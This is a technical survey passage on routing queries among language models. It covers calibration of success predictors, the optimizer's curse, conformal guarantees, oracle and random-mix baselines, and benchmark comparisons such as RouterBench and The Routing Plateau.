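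Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, measured both ranking and calibration on 3,000 mathematics problems, which they translated from English into nine languages. They fitted linear probes to the activations of Qwen3-4B to predict whether the model would succeed. On the nine other languages, a probe trained on English ranked the problems nearly as well as probes trained on each language (AUC of 0.729 versus 0.758), but its probabilities were much less well calibrated (ECE of 0.125 versus 0.031).

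### Which errors change the choice

Suppose two candidates have true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70 on some kind of query and cost the same.

| Error in the predictions | First candidate | Second candidate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.70 | first |
| Both 0.10 too low | 0.70 | 0.60 | first |
| Only the first too low, by 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.70 | second |

The equal shift changes nothing, but the shift for one candidate reverses the order and loses ten points of accuracy on these queries.

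Moving all predictions towards 0.5 keeps their order but distorts the trade-off between accuracy and cost. Suppose two candidates have true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.70, and their predictions are halfway between those values and 0.5, at 0.65 and 0.60. If the first candidate costs 0.8 cents more and λ is 0.1 for each cent, its extra penalty is 0.08. The true gain of 0.10 exceeds that penalty, but the predicted gain of 0.05 doesn't, so the router picks the second candidate.

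Halving the differences between predictions has the same effect as doubling λ. Tuning λ on validation queries to meet a budget compensates for this automatically, but setting λ from the value of a right answer does not. If the predictions for different candidate models are compressed by different amounts, no single λ can correct all of them.

Penalties on large weights are one cause of squeezing, because they shrink predictions towards 0.5. *MARS* (2026), a method for deciding when to stop running parallel attempts at a problem, notes this effect for the penalty in its logistic regression.

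### Platt scaling

Platt scaling corrects a candidate's predictions with a curve that has two parameters. John Platt published it in 1999. For each candidate m, the builder

1. sets aside calibration queries that played no part in training the predictor;
2. computes the logit of each prediction, z = log(p̂ / (1 − p̂));
3. finds the numbers a_m and b_m that minimise the cross-entropy between σ(a_m z + b_m) and the candidate's marks;
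4. replaces every later prediction with σ(a_m z + b_m).

The number b_m shifts the predictions up or down, and an a_m above 1 spreads them out. With a = 2 and b = 0, the squeezed predictions 0.65 and 0.60 become 0.78 and 0.69, close to the true values. With a = 1 and b = 0.77, the first candidate's prediction of 0.65, which was too low, becomes 0.80.

If a_m is positive, the candidate's queries stay in the same order, so its AUC doesn't change. The correction can change the order of the candidates on a query, which is how it affects routing. Milios and Pal apply Platt scaling to each of their success probes. Temperature scaling is a simpler version that fixes b at 0 and fits only a.

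### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher prediction should never mean a lower accuracy. It fits a rising staircase to each candidate's marks:

1. The builder sorts the calibration queries by prediction.
2. Each query starts as its own group, with its mark as the group's value.
3. Wherever a group has a lower value than the group before it, the builder merges the two and gives them their average mark.
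4. The merging continues until the values never fall.
5. A new prediction gets the value of the group it falls into.

Six queries are enough to show the merging:

| Prediction | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After one merge | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After two merges | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The staircase can take any rising shape but needs far more data than Platt scaling. In the example, it assigns a probability of 1 based on two queries. It also gives the three middle queries the same value, discarding any real difference between them.

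*UCCI* (2026) compared the methods in a cascade of two models, where the score comes from the small model's own output. The ECE was 0.12 without correction, 0.08 with temperature scaling and 0.03 with isotonic regression. These results are on the calibration set, which favours isotonic regression because it is more flexible. *UCCI* attributes the difference to an error that doesn't rise or fall steadily with the score, but isotonic regression can't correct that either, because it fits a step function that never decreases. A more likely explanation is that isotonic regression can fit more shapes than temperature scaling.

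### The effect of recalibration on routing

Paganelli and colleagues also measured how recalibration changes a router's choices. Their pool had eight candidates, including gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, the best single model. A separate regression for each candidate predicted its success from Qwen3-4B's activations. They trained one router on 2,100 English problems and another on the same number spread over ten languages. They then applied Platt scaling to the English router's predictions for each candidate, using correctness labels from validation problems in all ten languages.

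The table shows the results on test problems with λ = 0, so the routers optimized only for accuracy. AUC and Brier score are averages over the candidates and the nine languages other than English.

| Router | AUC | Brier score | Accuracy | Saving against the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.684 | 0.181 | 80.8% | 33.7% |
| English, recalibrated | 0.684 | 0.169 | 85.0% | 10.8% |
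| Ten languages | 0.734 | 0.152 | 86.6% | 13.0% |
| Best single model | – | – | 85.9% | – |

Recalibration raised the router's accuracy by 4.2 points. It did not change how each candidate model's predictions ranked the queries, so the whole gain came from making predictions comparable across models. The original router had often picked cheap models by mistake, and correcting this removed most of its cost saving. The recalibrated router was still less accurate than the best single model.

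Over the whole range of λ, recalibration closed 26% of the gap in value between the English router and the one trained on ten languages. One correction per candidate can't close more of the gap if the same prediction corresponds to different success rates in different languages, as it did here. Qwen3-4B solved 71.6% of the problems in English and 14.5% in Swahili.

### The optimizer's curse

The candidate with the highest predicted accuracy tends to be one whose prediction is too high. Suppose eleven candidates are each right 70% of the time on some type of query, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each prediction is correct on average, but the highest of the eleven averages about 0.78. With three candidates, the highest would average 0.74.

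James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007), they confirm with recalculated figures that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

The router can also choose the wrong model when one candidate's predictions are noisier than another's. Suppose that, on some set of queries, candidate A is right 70% of the time and candidate B 65%. A's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.02 and B's have one of 0.10, perhaps because B is new and has few labels. B then gets the higher prediction on about 31% of these queries, compared with about 4% if its predictions were as precise as A's.

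Recalibrating each candidate reduces this problem by pulling noisy predictions towards the candidate's average, but the problem can remain even with two perfectly calibrated predictors. In one example, half of the queries are about mathematics and half about programming.

| Query type | A predicted | A true | B predicted | B true | Router's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | B |
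| Programming | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | A |

Suppose A's predictor always returns 0.70 and A is right on 70% of all queries, while the predictions of B's accuracy are exactly right. The router uses A only where B's predicted accuracy is below 0.70. If A is right on only half of those queries, the router's predicted accuracy is 0.75 but its actual accuracy is 0.65, which is worse than the 0.70 from using either model on every query.

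The loss has no upper limit when predictions are right only on average. *Multicalibration Yields Better Matchings* (2025) gives an example with two options, here with numbers added. The first option is always worth 1 and the second is always worth 100. The estimate for the first is correct, but the estimate for the second is 10,000 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages 100. Picking the option with the higher estimate earns about 2 on average, while always picking the second would earn 100.

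The winner's curse also distorts evaluation if a builder judges a router by the router's own predictions. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, found that 53 of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* had estimated the benefit of a decision rule from a model's predictions. They also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, with data in which no assignment could beat a random one. With the usual method, they estimated employment gains of around 60%. Accurate and calibrated models didn't prevent the error, and neither did using separate data to choose the rule and to evaluate it.

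A builder with a complete label matrix avoids this bias by scoring the router on held-out marks. The risk is greater with logs that contain one answer per query, where predictions have to replace the missing marks. But held-out marks don't remove every form of the bias. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) argues that the bias also inflates earlier estimates of the oracle router's accuracy.

### Calibration for the decision

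The remedy is to require accurate predictions on the queries that each choice covers, and not just across all queries. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) introduced this requirement as decision calibration. *Model Ensembling for Constrained Optimization* (2024) describes it as making predictions unbiased conditional on the action taken. For a router, the condition is

average of p̂_m(x) = average of y(x,m) over all queries with r(x) = k

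for every pair of candidates m and k. In the example, A's predictions fail this test twice. On the programming queries, which go to A, they average 0.70 when A is right on 50%. On the mathematics queries, which go to B, they average 0.70 when A is right on 90%.

A builder can correct such errors by grouping held-out queries by the router's choice and adjusting each candidate's predictions by its average error in each group. A's predicted accuracy is then 0.90 on mathematics and 0.50 on programming. The router switches both choices and reaches an accuracy of 0.75, the best possible here. Since the choices have changed, the builder has to check the groups again and repeat the correction if necessary.

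If the condition holds exactly, the router can't do worse than the best single model. On each query the router sends to candidate k, k has the highest predicted value, so k's average predicted value over that group of queries is at least as high as any other candidate's. Under the condition, these averages are correct for every candidate, so k's true average value is also at least as high. Adding up the groups gives the result. With a cost weight, the predicted costs also have to be right on average in each group.

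The condition depends on λ, because changing λ changes which queries each candidate receives. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) therefore requires accurate estimates across all relevant loss functions and decision rules. This takes a lot of data, because a pool of eleven candidates has 121 averages to check for each λ, and a candidate that the router seldom picks receives few queries.

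### Guarantees from held-out data

Calibration describes averages, so a low ECE on validation queries does not bound how often a router will choose wrongly. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) makes this point about its own system, which uses temperature scaling or isotonic regression to decide when a small model should hand a step to a larger one. Conformal methods do provide a bound, by choosing a threshold on held-out data with an allowance for the limited sample size.

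The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that the calibration queries and the new query are equally likely to have arrived in any order. This holds if all the queries are drawn at random from the same unchanging mix. It fails when users start asking different kinds of questions.

Hao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *RACER*, use such a threshold to choose a set of models for each query:

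1. The router's predictions give each candidate a score, where lower means more likely to be right.
2. For a threshold t, the set contains every candidate with a score of at most t, so a higher t gives larger sets.
3. On n calibration queries, the builder counts the misses, which are queries whose set contains no correct model.
4. The builder picks the smallest t for which (misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

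With 999 calibration queries and α = 0.05, the builder can accept up to 49 misses and still have at most a 5% chance that the set for a new query contains no correct model. This bound holds even if the predictor is poorly calibrated, though the sets will be larger. RACER also allows an empty set, which counts as correct if every model would have failed.

The bound applies to the set of models, but the user receives one answer. *CopRoute* (Kasa, Kasa and Gupta, 2026) builds the set from models that succeed where the others fail, which needs fewer calls than RACER. On MMLU with α = 0.10, it called an average of 2.99 models per query and returned the answer of the one with the highest predicted accuracy. That answer was right 80.97% of the time, at a cost of $1.90 per thousand queries. The best single model was right 81.39% of the time for $1.43. That model alone couldn't meet the 10% target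 because it missed 18.6% of queries, but it would have given the user more right answers.

*Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) applies the idea to a router that picks one of two models. A violation occurs when the cheap model is wrong and the expensive one would have been right. A logistic regression on the query embedding predicts whether the cheap model is safe to use, and the router picks the cheap model when the prediction reaches a threshold.

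For each threshold, the method computes an upper confidence limit on the violation rate among the queries that would go to the cheap model. For example, 30 violations in 200 queries give a rate of 15% and an upper limit of about 19% at 90% confidence. The method then chooses the lowest threshold whose limit is at most α. The guarantee is that, with 90% probability over the choice of calibration data, the true violation rate is at most α.

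They tested this with Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-4, against a threshold that only had to meet the target on validation data.

| Test | Target | Method | Sent to Mixtral | Violations | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30% | conformal | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35% |
| GSM8K | 30% | validation only | 59.6% | 31.7% | 58% |
| MMLU | 20% | conformal | 90.3% | 19.1% | 87% |
| MMLU | 20% | validation only | 92.6% | 19.6% | 90% |

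The validation-only threshold missed its target on GSM8K and the conformal threshold met both of its targets, but these results come from a single split of the data. The guarantee requires that the violation rate never rise as the threshold rises, which held at 99.3% of steps on GSM8K. The GSM8K target was lenient, since 28% of the problems sent to Mixtral got a wrong answer that GPT-4 would have avoided. The bound applies to the average over queries, so the rate could be much higher for a single MMLU subject.

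### Choosing the cheapest router that passes

Builders often choose a router by trying many settings on validation data and deploying the cheapest one that meets a quality target. The optimizer's curse arises again in this choice. Suppose the target is 80% accuracy and a router's true accuracy is 79%. On 400 validation queries, it has about a 34% chance of passing. If ten such cheap routers made independent mistakes, at least one would pass 98% of the time, and the builder would deploy it.

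In *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails*, Hu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) audited this practice on RouterBench. They randomly split each of 19 task families 20 times, using 20% of the data to build a set of routers, 20% to check them and 60% to test the chosen one. Some of the routers could decline to answer. The targets set a maximum error rate among answered queries (30%, 50% or 70%) and a minimum share of queries answered (40% or 60%).

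The cheapest router that passed the check missed at least one target on the test data in 32.22% of deployments, by 3.15 percentage points on average. In more than half of these failures, the router missed only the target for the share of queries answered, which a router that always answers would meet. Choosing the router on one sample and checking it on another lowered the failure rate to 21.08%, but a router passed the check in only 63% of cases.

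Requiring some room to spare worked much better:

| Rule | Router deployed | Failures among deployed routers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that passes | 91.82% | 32.22% |
| Pass by at least 0.05 | 87.72% | 7.25% |
| Pass by at least 0.10 | 86.32% | 1.78% |
| MARC-P | 85.79% | 0.73% |
| Learn-then-Test | 78.38% | 0.12% |

MARC-P is Hu and colleagues' rule. It resamples the checking data to get a pessimistic estimate of each router's error rate and share of answered queries, and both must clear their targets by 0.05. Among the routers that qualify, it considers those within 25% of the lowest cost and picks the one with the widest margin. It has no formal guarantee, unlike Learn-then-Test, an established statistical procedure.

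When the objective is average cost, the safer routers chosen by MARC-P cost two to three times as much per query as the cheapest routers that passed. They cost about the same as routers chosen with a fixed margin of 0.10, so most of the benefit is available without the resampling.

Routers that learn from query embeddings had the same problem. Hu and colleagues built 48 versions of CARROT's nearest-neighbour router for ten datasets, and the cheapest one that passed failed in 334 of 983 deployments. MARC-P reduced the failures to 31 of 828. Milios and Pal's routers, which always answer, also missed their accuracy targets. For each of ten targets, Milios and Pal chose the cheapest setting that met it on calibration data, and the chosen settings fell short by 2.2 to 5.3 points on test data.

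More checking data helps. Hu and colleagues increased it from 10% to 40% of each dataset while keeping the margin at 0.05. This reduced the share of all cases in which they deployed a router that then failed, from 10.73% to 3.16%.

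## Baselines and upper bounds for measuring a router

An accuracy of 75% can be a good or a poor result for a router, depending on the models it chooses among. Researchers therefore compare a router with a baseline that ignores the queries and with an upper bound on any router's accuracy.

### Points, curves and areas

The simplest way to test a router is to fix the cost weight λ, run the router on test queries, and record its accuracy and average cost per query. This gives one point on a plot of accuracy against cost. Comparisons of accuracy alone use λ = 0, where cost has no effect on routing.

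One point can't rank two routers if one is cheaper and the other more accurate. Raising λ makes a router pick cheaper candidates, and the resulting points trace a cost-accuracy curve. If one router's curve lies above another's at every cost, it is the better router. If the curves cross, a researcher can compare the areas under them. Hu, Bieker and colleagues (2024), in *RouterBench*, define the score as

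area score = 1 / (c_max − c_min) × ∫ A(c) dc, from c_min to c_max

where A(c) is the router's accuracy at an average cost of c. The score is the average accuracy over all budgets in the range, with every budget counting equally. Equal weighting can hide a router's strengths. If three candidates cost 0.1, 1 and 50 cents per query, 98% of the range lies above 1 cent, so skill in choosing between the two cheap models hardly affects the score.

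### The random-mix baseline

Suppose model A costs 1 cent per query and is right 60% of the time, while model C costs 9 cents and is right 80% of the time. Someone who sends each query to C with probability t, and otherwise to A, pays 1 + 8t cents per query on average and is right 60 + 20t percent of the time. With t = 0.5, that is 70% accuracy for 5 cents. On a plot of accuracy against cost, varying t from 0 to 1 gives every point on the straight line between the two models, without using any information about the queries.

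A router that scores 68% for 5 cents does worse than a random mix of the models at the same cost, even though it keeps 85% of C's accuracy at 56% of its cost. The random mix is a fair baseline because it needs only each candidate's average accuracy and cost, which anyone with a label matrix already has. A router has to beat it at the same cost to show that it gains anything from the queries. Ong and colleagues used the same baseline in their tests with two models.

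With more candidates, the baseline mixes whichever two models give the highest accuracy at each budget. If model B costs 5 cents and is right 65% of the time, it lies below the line from A to C, so the baseline never uses it. If B were right 75% of the time, the baseline would mix A and B for budgets below 5 cents, and B and C for larger budgets. Hu and colleagues call this baseline the Zero router. When cost doesn't matter, the baseline is the best single model.

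Which single model is best can depend on the scoring rule. Lee ranked 14 models by ten scoring rules, which differed in how they treated repeated runs, cut-off answers and languages, and five models came first under at least one rule. The leader was never more than 2.72 points ahead. A router's gain of a point or two can therefore depend on which model the researcher picked as the baseline. Researchers should pick the baseline using training data, because the model that leads on the test queries may be ahead by chance.

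### RouterBench

Hu and colleagues, several of them at Martian, a company that sells routing, released RouterBench in 2024. It lets researchers test a router by looking up stored results, as ASlib does for classical solvers. It contains more than 405,000 results. Eleven models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Mistral 7B, answered seven public test sets on common sense, general knowledge, conversation, mathematics and programming. The team added 800 queries from users of a search company, along with three systems that could search the web.

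They tested two correctness predictors, nearest neighbours and a small neural network, training on 70% of the queries for each task. Both routers matched the best single models at a similar or lower cost, but neither clearly beat the random mix. Their area scores were higher than the mix's on MMLU and Winogrande, about equal on HellaSwag and GSM8K, and lower on ARC-Challenge and MBPP. The researchers reported the best of several settings for each predictor, which if anything favoured the routers. But each test covered a single set of questions, so the routers could gain little by recognising the type of task.

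The routers did better on the search queries, where all of them clearly beat the random mix. They picked up signs such as "2024" in a query and sent it to a system with web access. The candidates differed here in a way that the routers could detect from the query's wording.

The oracle router scored far higher than any predictor, and its cost was low. It seldom chose GPT-4 and often chose WizardLM-13B and Mistral 7B, which were right only about half the time, because it could pick them exactly when they were right.

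### Luck in the oracle's score

If two models each have a 50% chance of answering any given input correctly, independently of each other, the oracle scores 0.75 and the best possible router scores 0.5. The oracle's extra 0.25 is luck, because it is scored on one recorded answer from each model and picks whichever happened to be right.

Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates the two quantities. If p_m is model m's probability of answering the query correctly, then

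one-pick ceiling = maxₘ p_m

observed oracle = 1 − Πₘ (1 − p_m)

The formula for the observed oracle assumes that the models' random errors are independent. If the two models that are each right half the time always succeeded together, the observed oracle would be 0.5, and if they never succeeded together, it would be 1. The observed oracle can be far above the ceiling in a pool of weak models. For ten models that are each right 10% of the time, the ceiling is 0.10 and the observed oracle is 0.65. Adding a model that is always right would raise both to 1.

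To measure the difference, Chen used 30 stored answers per question from each of 11 open models.

| Test | Best single model | One-pick ceiling | Observed oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 82.6% | 87.7% | 91.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.4% | 82.7% | 87.8% |

Luck accounts for 12%, 41% and 14% of the gap between the best single model and the observed oracle. Chen also tested a nearest-neighbour router on 100 of the MATH-500 problems. It scored 79.7%, slightly less than the 80.0% scored by the model that did best in training. The observed oracle on those problems was 88.3% and the ceiling was 85.0%, so no router could have closed 3.3 points of the 8.6-point gap between the nearest-neighbour router and the oracle.

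The same problem affects scores that divide by the oracle's result. Garg and Sagtani propose dividing a router's accuracy by the share of queries that at least one candidate solved, so that a perfect router would score 1. But with the two half-right models, the best possible router would score only 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67.

### RouterEval and large pools

Huang, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *RouterEval*, collected more than 200 million results from over 8,500 models on 12 test sets. They drew 100 random pools of each size and found that the oracle's average score rose quickly as pools grew. They also defined a partial oracle, which makes the oracle's choice with probability p and otherwise picks a candidate at random. Its accuracy is

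p × oracle's accuracy + (1 − p) × average accuracy of the candidates

Most partial oracles with p of at least 0.5 also improved quickly as the pool grew. Huang and colleagues conclude that routing among many weak models is a promising way to reach high performance.

Their most striking example is a pool of ten models, chosen to maximize the oracle score, which reaches 95% even though none of the models is right on more than 30% of MMLU. MMLU questions have four options, so a random guess is right 25% of the time, and ten independent guessers would give an observed oracle of 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. The example is therefore weak evidence that the models have different knowledge.

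The routers tested mostly did no better than the best single model. With five candidate models on MMLU, the best of five routers scored 70%, a relative gain of about 2% over the best single model, while the oracle scored 92%.

### Correcting the oracle's score

*The Capability Frontier*, published in June 2026 by Bradley Fowler and colleagues, who are mainly at Martian, measures how much room for improvement remains once luck is removed. They ran 21 models ten times on each question of 16 benchmarks, including programming, medicine and reasoning. They estimated each model's chance of success on a question by its average mark over the ten answers. Taking the highest of these averages still gives too high a result, because of the optimizer's curse. If the models are equally good on a question, the excess is roughly

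bias ≈ σ √(2 ln L / G)

where σ is the standard deviation of a single mark, L the number of models and G the number of answers per model. Four times as many answers halve the bias. The table gives exact values for models that are each right half the time, so the true ceiling is always 0.50.

| Answers per model | Measured oracle, 2 models | Measured oracle, 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
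| 10 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.63 |

The formula overstates the bias for small samples. For 21 models and ten answers, it gives 0.39, but the true bias is 0.29. In simulations, Fowler and colleagues found that the bias declines at a steady rate only from about 50 answers per model, and that the rate varies when the models' results are correlated.

They corrected the bias in two ways:

- **Extrapolation.** They computed the oracle's score for different numbers of answers, fitted a falling curve, and took the level it approaches as the number of answers grows. Because ten answers are too few for the simple form α + βG^(−a), they used a more flexible curve with five adjustable numbers. That is a lot to fit to ten points.
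- **A statistical model of the answers.** This gives each question a difficulty and a topic, and each language model an aptitude for each topic. A small neural network turns difficulty and aptitude into a probability of success. Since the estimates draw on many questions, a lucky run on one question has little effect. But a real advantage on a single question would also mostly disappear if the model didn't share it with the rest of the topic.

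The main results use extrapolation, with the statistical model as a check. The correction lowered the oracle's average accuracy only from 89.4% to 88.8%, although on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench it fell from 53.6% to 49.1%. The bias in accuracy was small because a model's ten answers to a question were usually all right or all wrong. The correction had a larger effect on cost. Without it, the oracle appeared about a third cheaper than it was.

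Lu and colleagues tested whether lucky answers inflated the oracle's accuracy by marking a model as right on a query only if most of its ten answers were right. This lowered the oracle's accuracy only from 82.7% to 81.7%. But a majority vote doesn't measure the highest accuracy a router can expect when it picks one model per query and gets one answer, since a model that is right 60% of the time will usually count as fully correct.

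### Headroom with and without answer-checking

*The Capability Frontier* claims in its title that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. That figure is based on a gain over the best single model, and most of that gain depends on checking answers after the models have written them.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average cut in errors | Calls per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | – | 1 |
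| Corrected oracle, choosing before any answer | 88.8% | 54% | 1 |
| One answer from every model, perfect judge | 91.7% | 66% | 21 |
| Ten answers from every model, perfect judge | 95.2% | 82% | 210 |

Only the 54% applies to a router that chooses before any model answers, and it assumes that the router is given every model's chance of success on every question. It is also an average of 16 percentages, including an 80% cut in errors on HumanEval's Python problems, where accuracy rises from 97.4% to 99.5%. Calculated from the average accuracies, the error rate falls from 17.6% to 11.2%, a cut of 36%. At equal accuracy, the corrected oracle costs 85% less on average than the best single model.

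The last two rows of the table assume a perfect, free judge. Even with a free judge, the average cost per question rises from $0.17 for the best single model to $0.93 with one answer from every model and $9.34 with ten answers from each. An ordinary oracle would also score roughly 91.7% on a benchmark with one recorded answer per model, about three points above what any router could reach.

Real judges make mistakes. Hu and colleagues simulated a cascade whose judge gave the wrong verdict at a fixed rate. The cascade clearly beat the random mix at error rates up to 10%, but its performance could fall rapidly above 20%.

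### What the query alone can reveal

Even after luck is removed, a router may be unable to reach the rest of the headroom. Suppose four models know none of the answers on a four-option test, and one always picks A, another B, another C and another D. Each is right 25% of the time, and the oracle is always right. Repeating the runs doesn't change these scores, because each model always gives the same answer. But a router could beat 25% only by working out the answers itself.

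*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* therefore distinguishes three gains over the best single model: the oracle's gain, the largest gain possible from a stated signal such as the query text or its task type, and the gain of a router that someone has actually trained. The gain possible from a signal Z is

E[maxₘ P(m is right | Z)] − accuracy of the best single model

It can't exceed the oracle's gain or fall below zero, although a trained router can do worse than the best single model.

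The experiments used eight small open models on four test sets of 200 to 300 questions. The table's last column gives 95% limits for the gain of the best of eleven fixed policies, which were the eight models used alone and three trained routers.

| Test | Oracle's gain (points) | Best router's gain (points) | Share recovered | Limits for the best of eleven (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 9.7 | 1.4 | 14.4% | 0 to 12.2 |
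| HellaSwag | 28.0 | 2.6 | 9.3% | 0 to 18.8 |
| GSM8K | 20.0 | 1.5 | 7.5% | 0 to 20.9 |
| MMLU | 30.7 | 2.3 | 7.6% | 0 to 17.5 |

The study concludes that routers can realise only a small share of the oracle's gain, but its intervals are too wide to settle this. They include zero, so the data don't establish that any of the eleven policies beat the best single model, but they also include gains of 12 to 21 points. The analysis does show that on MMLU all eleven policies fall at least 17.5 points short of the oracle. Part of that gap may come from consistent guessing, as in the four-letter example. At least one of eight independent guessers would be right on 90% of four-option questions, which is close to the oracle's 91.3% on MMLU.

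A router's failure doesn't prove that the query contains no useful information, since another predictor might find some. A firm limit can be established only for a signal with a few values. If the router's only input is the task type, the best it can do is use the best model for each type. Lee's table does that, so the 21 of 29 questions it recovered are a slightly optimistic estimate of the limit for that signal.

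No such calculation is available for the full text of a query. The best trained router gives a lower bound on what a router can achieve, and the corrected oracle gives an upper bound. The lower bound varies widely between pools of models. Varshney and colleagues' activation router closed 46% of the measured gap in their pool of frontier models, several times the share closed with the eight small models.

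## How well current predictors choose

In 2026, three research groups each tested many routers on a common set of queries. One group measured how far the routers fell short of the oracle router, another compared them with the best single model, and the third compared them with a random mix of two models. No router came close to the oracle, and many did no better than the simpler baselines.

### Twenty-one methods on five benchmarks

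Lu and colleagues' *The Routing Plateau* compares 21 routing methods, including nearest neighbours, clustering, classifiers, ranking routers and item response theory. The team tested each method with six query encoders, from the small MiniLM-L6 to the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B. For each combination, they tried up to 15 network designs, kept the five that did best on validation queries, and retrained them with four more random seeds.

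The table shows the results ignoring cost, averaged over the encoders. Nine-by-30k is the team's own benchmark, with about 31,000 queries from 57 datasets. The last two columns cover hard queries, which few of the candidates answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Best method | Spread of top five (points) | Gap to oracle (points) | Hard queries | Their share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
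| RouterBench | 11 | 80.39% | 0.04 | 11.3 | 13.2% | 64% |
| Nine-by-30k | 9 | 68.38% | 0.07 | 14.3 | 14.0% | 65% |
| EmbedLLM | 112 | 67.51% | 0.52 | 30.5 | 43.2% | 81% |
| R2-Bench | 10 | 82.12% | 0.23 | 12.7 | 16.0% | 68% |
| SPROUT | 13 | 86.85% | 0.21 | 11.1 | 8.5% | 53% |

The top five methods' average scores across the five benchmarks differed by only 0.22 points. kNN came second with 76.95%, just behind a trained router called Zooter with 77.01%. Lu and colleagues resampled the test queries 10,000 times and found no significant difference between the pairs of top-five methods they tested. The choice of encoder also mattered little. The best combination of method and encoder on each benchmark was still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle.

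The published scores allow an estimate of how much the routers gained over the best single model, which these gaps don't show. On RouterBench, four of the six versions of IRT-Router scored exactly 80.27%, presumably because they sent every query to the same model. That is 11.4 points below the oracle, which matches the smallest gap the team reports between the oracle and the best single model. If 80.27% is the best single model's score, the best router beat it by about 0.1 points. On EmbedLLM, the oracle led the best single model by 37.2 points and the best router by 30.5, so the best router gained nearly 7 points over the best single model. Routers that are almost equally accurate can therefore barely improve on the best single model in one pool and clearly improve on it in another.

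The top methods also performed similarly within subjects, not only on average across them. In each of the four Nine-by-30k subject groups with at least 100 test queries, the top five methods were 0.22 to 1.22 points apart, and the best was 6.5 to 15.6 points below the oracle. Methods differed more when cost was weighted heavily, as in the RouterBench results described earlier, where kNN and clustering led.

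### Hard queries and exchanged errors

To find out why the routers perform so similarly, Lu and colleagues separated the hard queries from the rest. They call a query hard if the number of candidates that answered it correctly is at most three or 30% of the pool, whichever is larger. The routers trailed the oracle by 52 to 66 points on hard queries and by 5 to 11 points on the others.

Part of that difference follows from the definition. When three of nine models are right, a random pick succeeds a third of the time and the oracle always succeeds. kNN was right on 34% of the hard queries in Nine-by-30k. The routers' choices of model are more informative. Routers picked nearly the same mix of models on hard queries as on all queries, and favoured the one with the best average, even though the right answers to hard queries came from many different models in the pool. The team concludes that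 routers mostly learn how good each model is in general, and little about which one will succeed on a particular query.

Two routers with the same accuracy can choose different models. Among the 66 pairs formed from 12 of the routers, some chose different models on as many as 70% of queries. Most of these disagreements didn't affect accuracy, because both choices were right or both were wrong. On SPROUT, if two typical routers disagree on 500 queries, exactly one of them is right on about 48, and the better router is right on only two or three more of those than the other. The team calls this error exchange.

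Error exchange could mean that each router has learned something the others haven't, or that the routers score several candidates nearly equally and break the near-ties differently. The concordance results fit the second explanation better. Concordance is the fraction of model pairs, among those where one model answered a query correctly and the other didn't, in which the predictor gave the correct model the higher score. Suppose A and C are right, B is wrong, and the predictions are 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.5 for C. The predictor orders A and B correctly but C and B incorrectly, so its concordance on this query is 0.5.

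| Benchmark | kNN | Eleven other routers |
|---|---|---|
| R2-Bench | 0.887 | 0.874–0.887 |
| SPROUT | 0.805 | 0.794–0.804 |
| RouterBench | 0.768 | 0.762–0.772 |
| EmbedLLM | 0.680 | 0.676–0.686 |
| Nine-by-30k | 0.665 | 0.637–0.667 |

Random scores would give 0.5, but a predictor that always ranked the models by their average accuracy would also beat 0.5, so these values don't show how much the routers learn from the query. No router exceeded kNN by more than 0.006, and the trained routers were no better than kNN on hard queries. Li's earlier comparison of predictors had already found that kNN performs about as well as far more complex methods.

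To check for lucky answers, the team relabelled Nine-by-30k using the majority of ten answers from each model, and calculated that 93% of the gap between the oracle and the router remained. But that calculation compares the oracle's accuracy under the new labels with the router's accuracy under the old ones. Relabelling would probably have raised the router's score too, leaving a smaller gap.

### Thirteen times as much training data

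Weak results could also come from too little training, so Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set from 23,027 to 302,371 queries, with answers from all nine candidate models, and kept the same test queries. They also tried a larger encoder and trained the encoder together with the router. The table gives the mean accuracy of eight routers.

| Change | Mean accuracy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
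| None | 68.14% | – |
| Larger encoder | 68.27% | 0.13 |
| Trained encoder | 68.56% | 0.42 |
| More data | 68.61% | 0.47 |
| More data and trained encoder | 69.33% | 1.19 |
| All three | 69.38% | 1.24 |

All eight routers improved, by 0.31 to 2.13 points, but they were still 13.3 points below the oracle on average. Their mean concordance was 0.680, and no earlier router had exceeded 0.667. kNN used the extra data and the larger encoder without encoder training, and its score of 69.38% equaled the mean of the eight.

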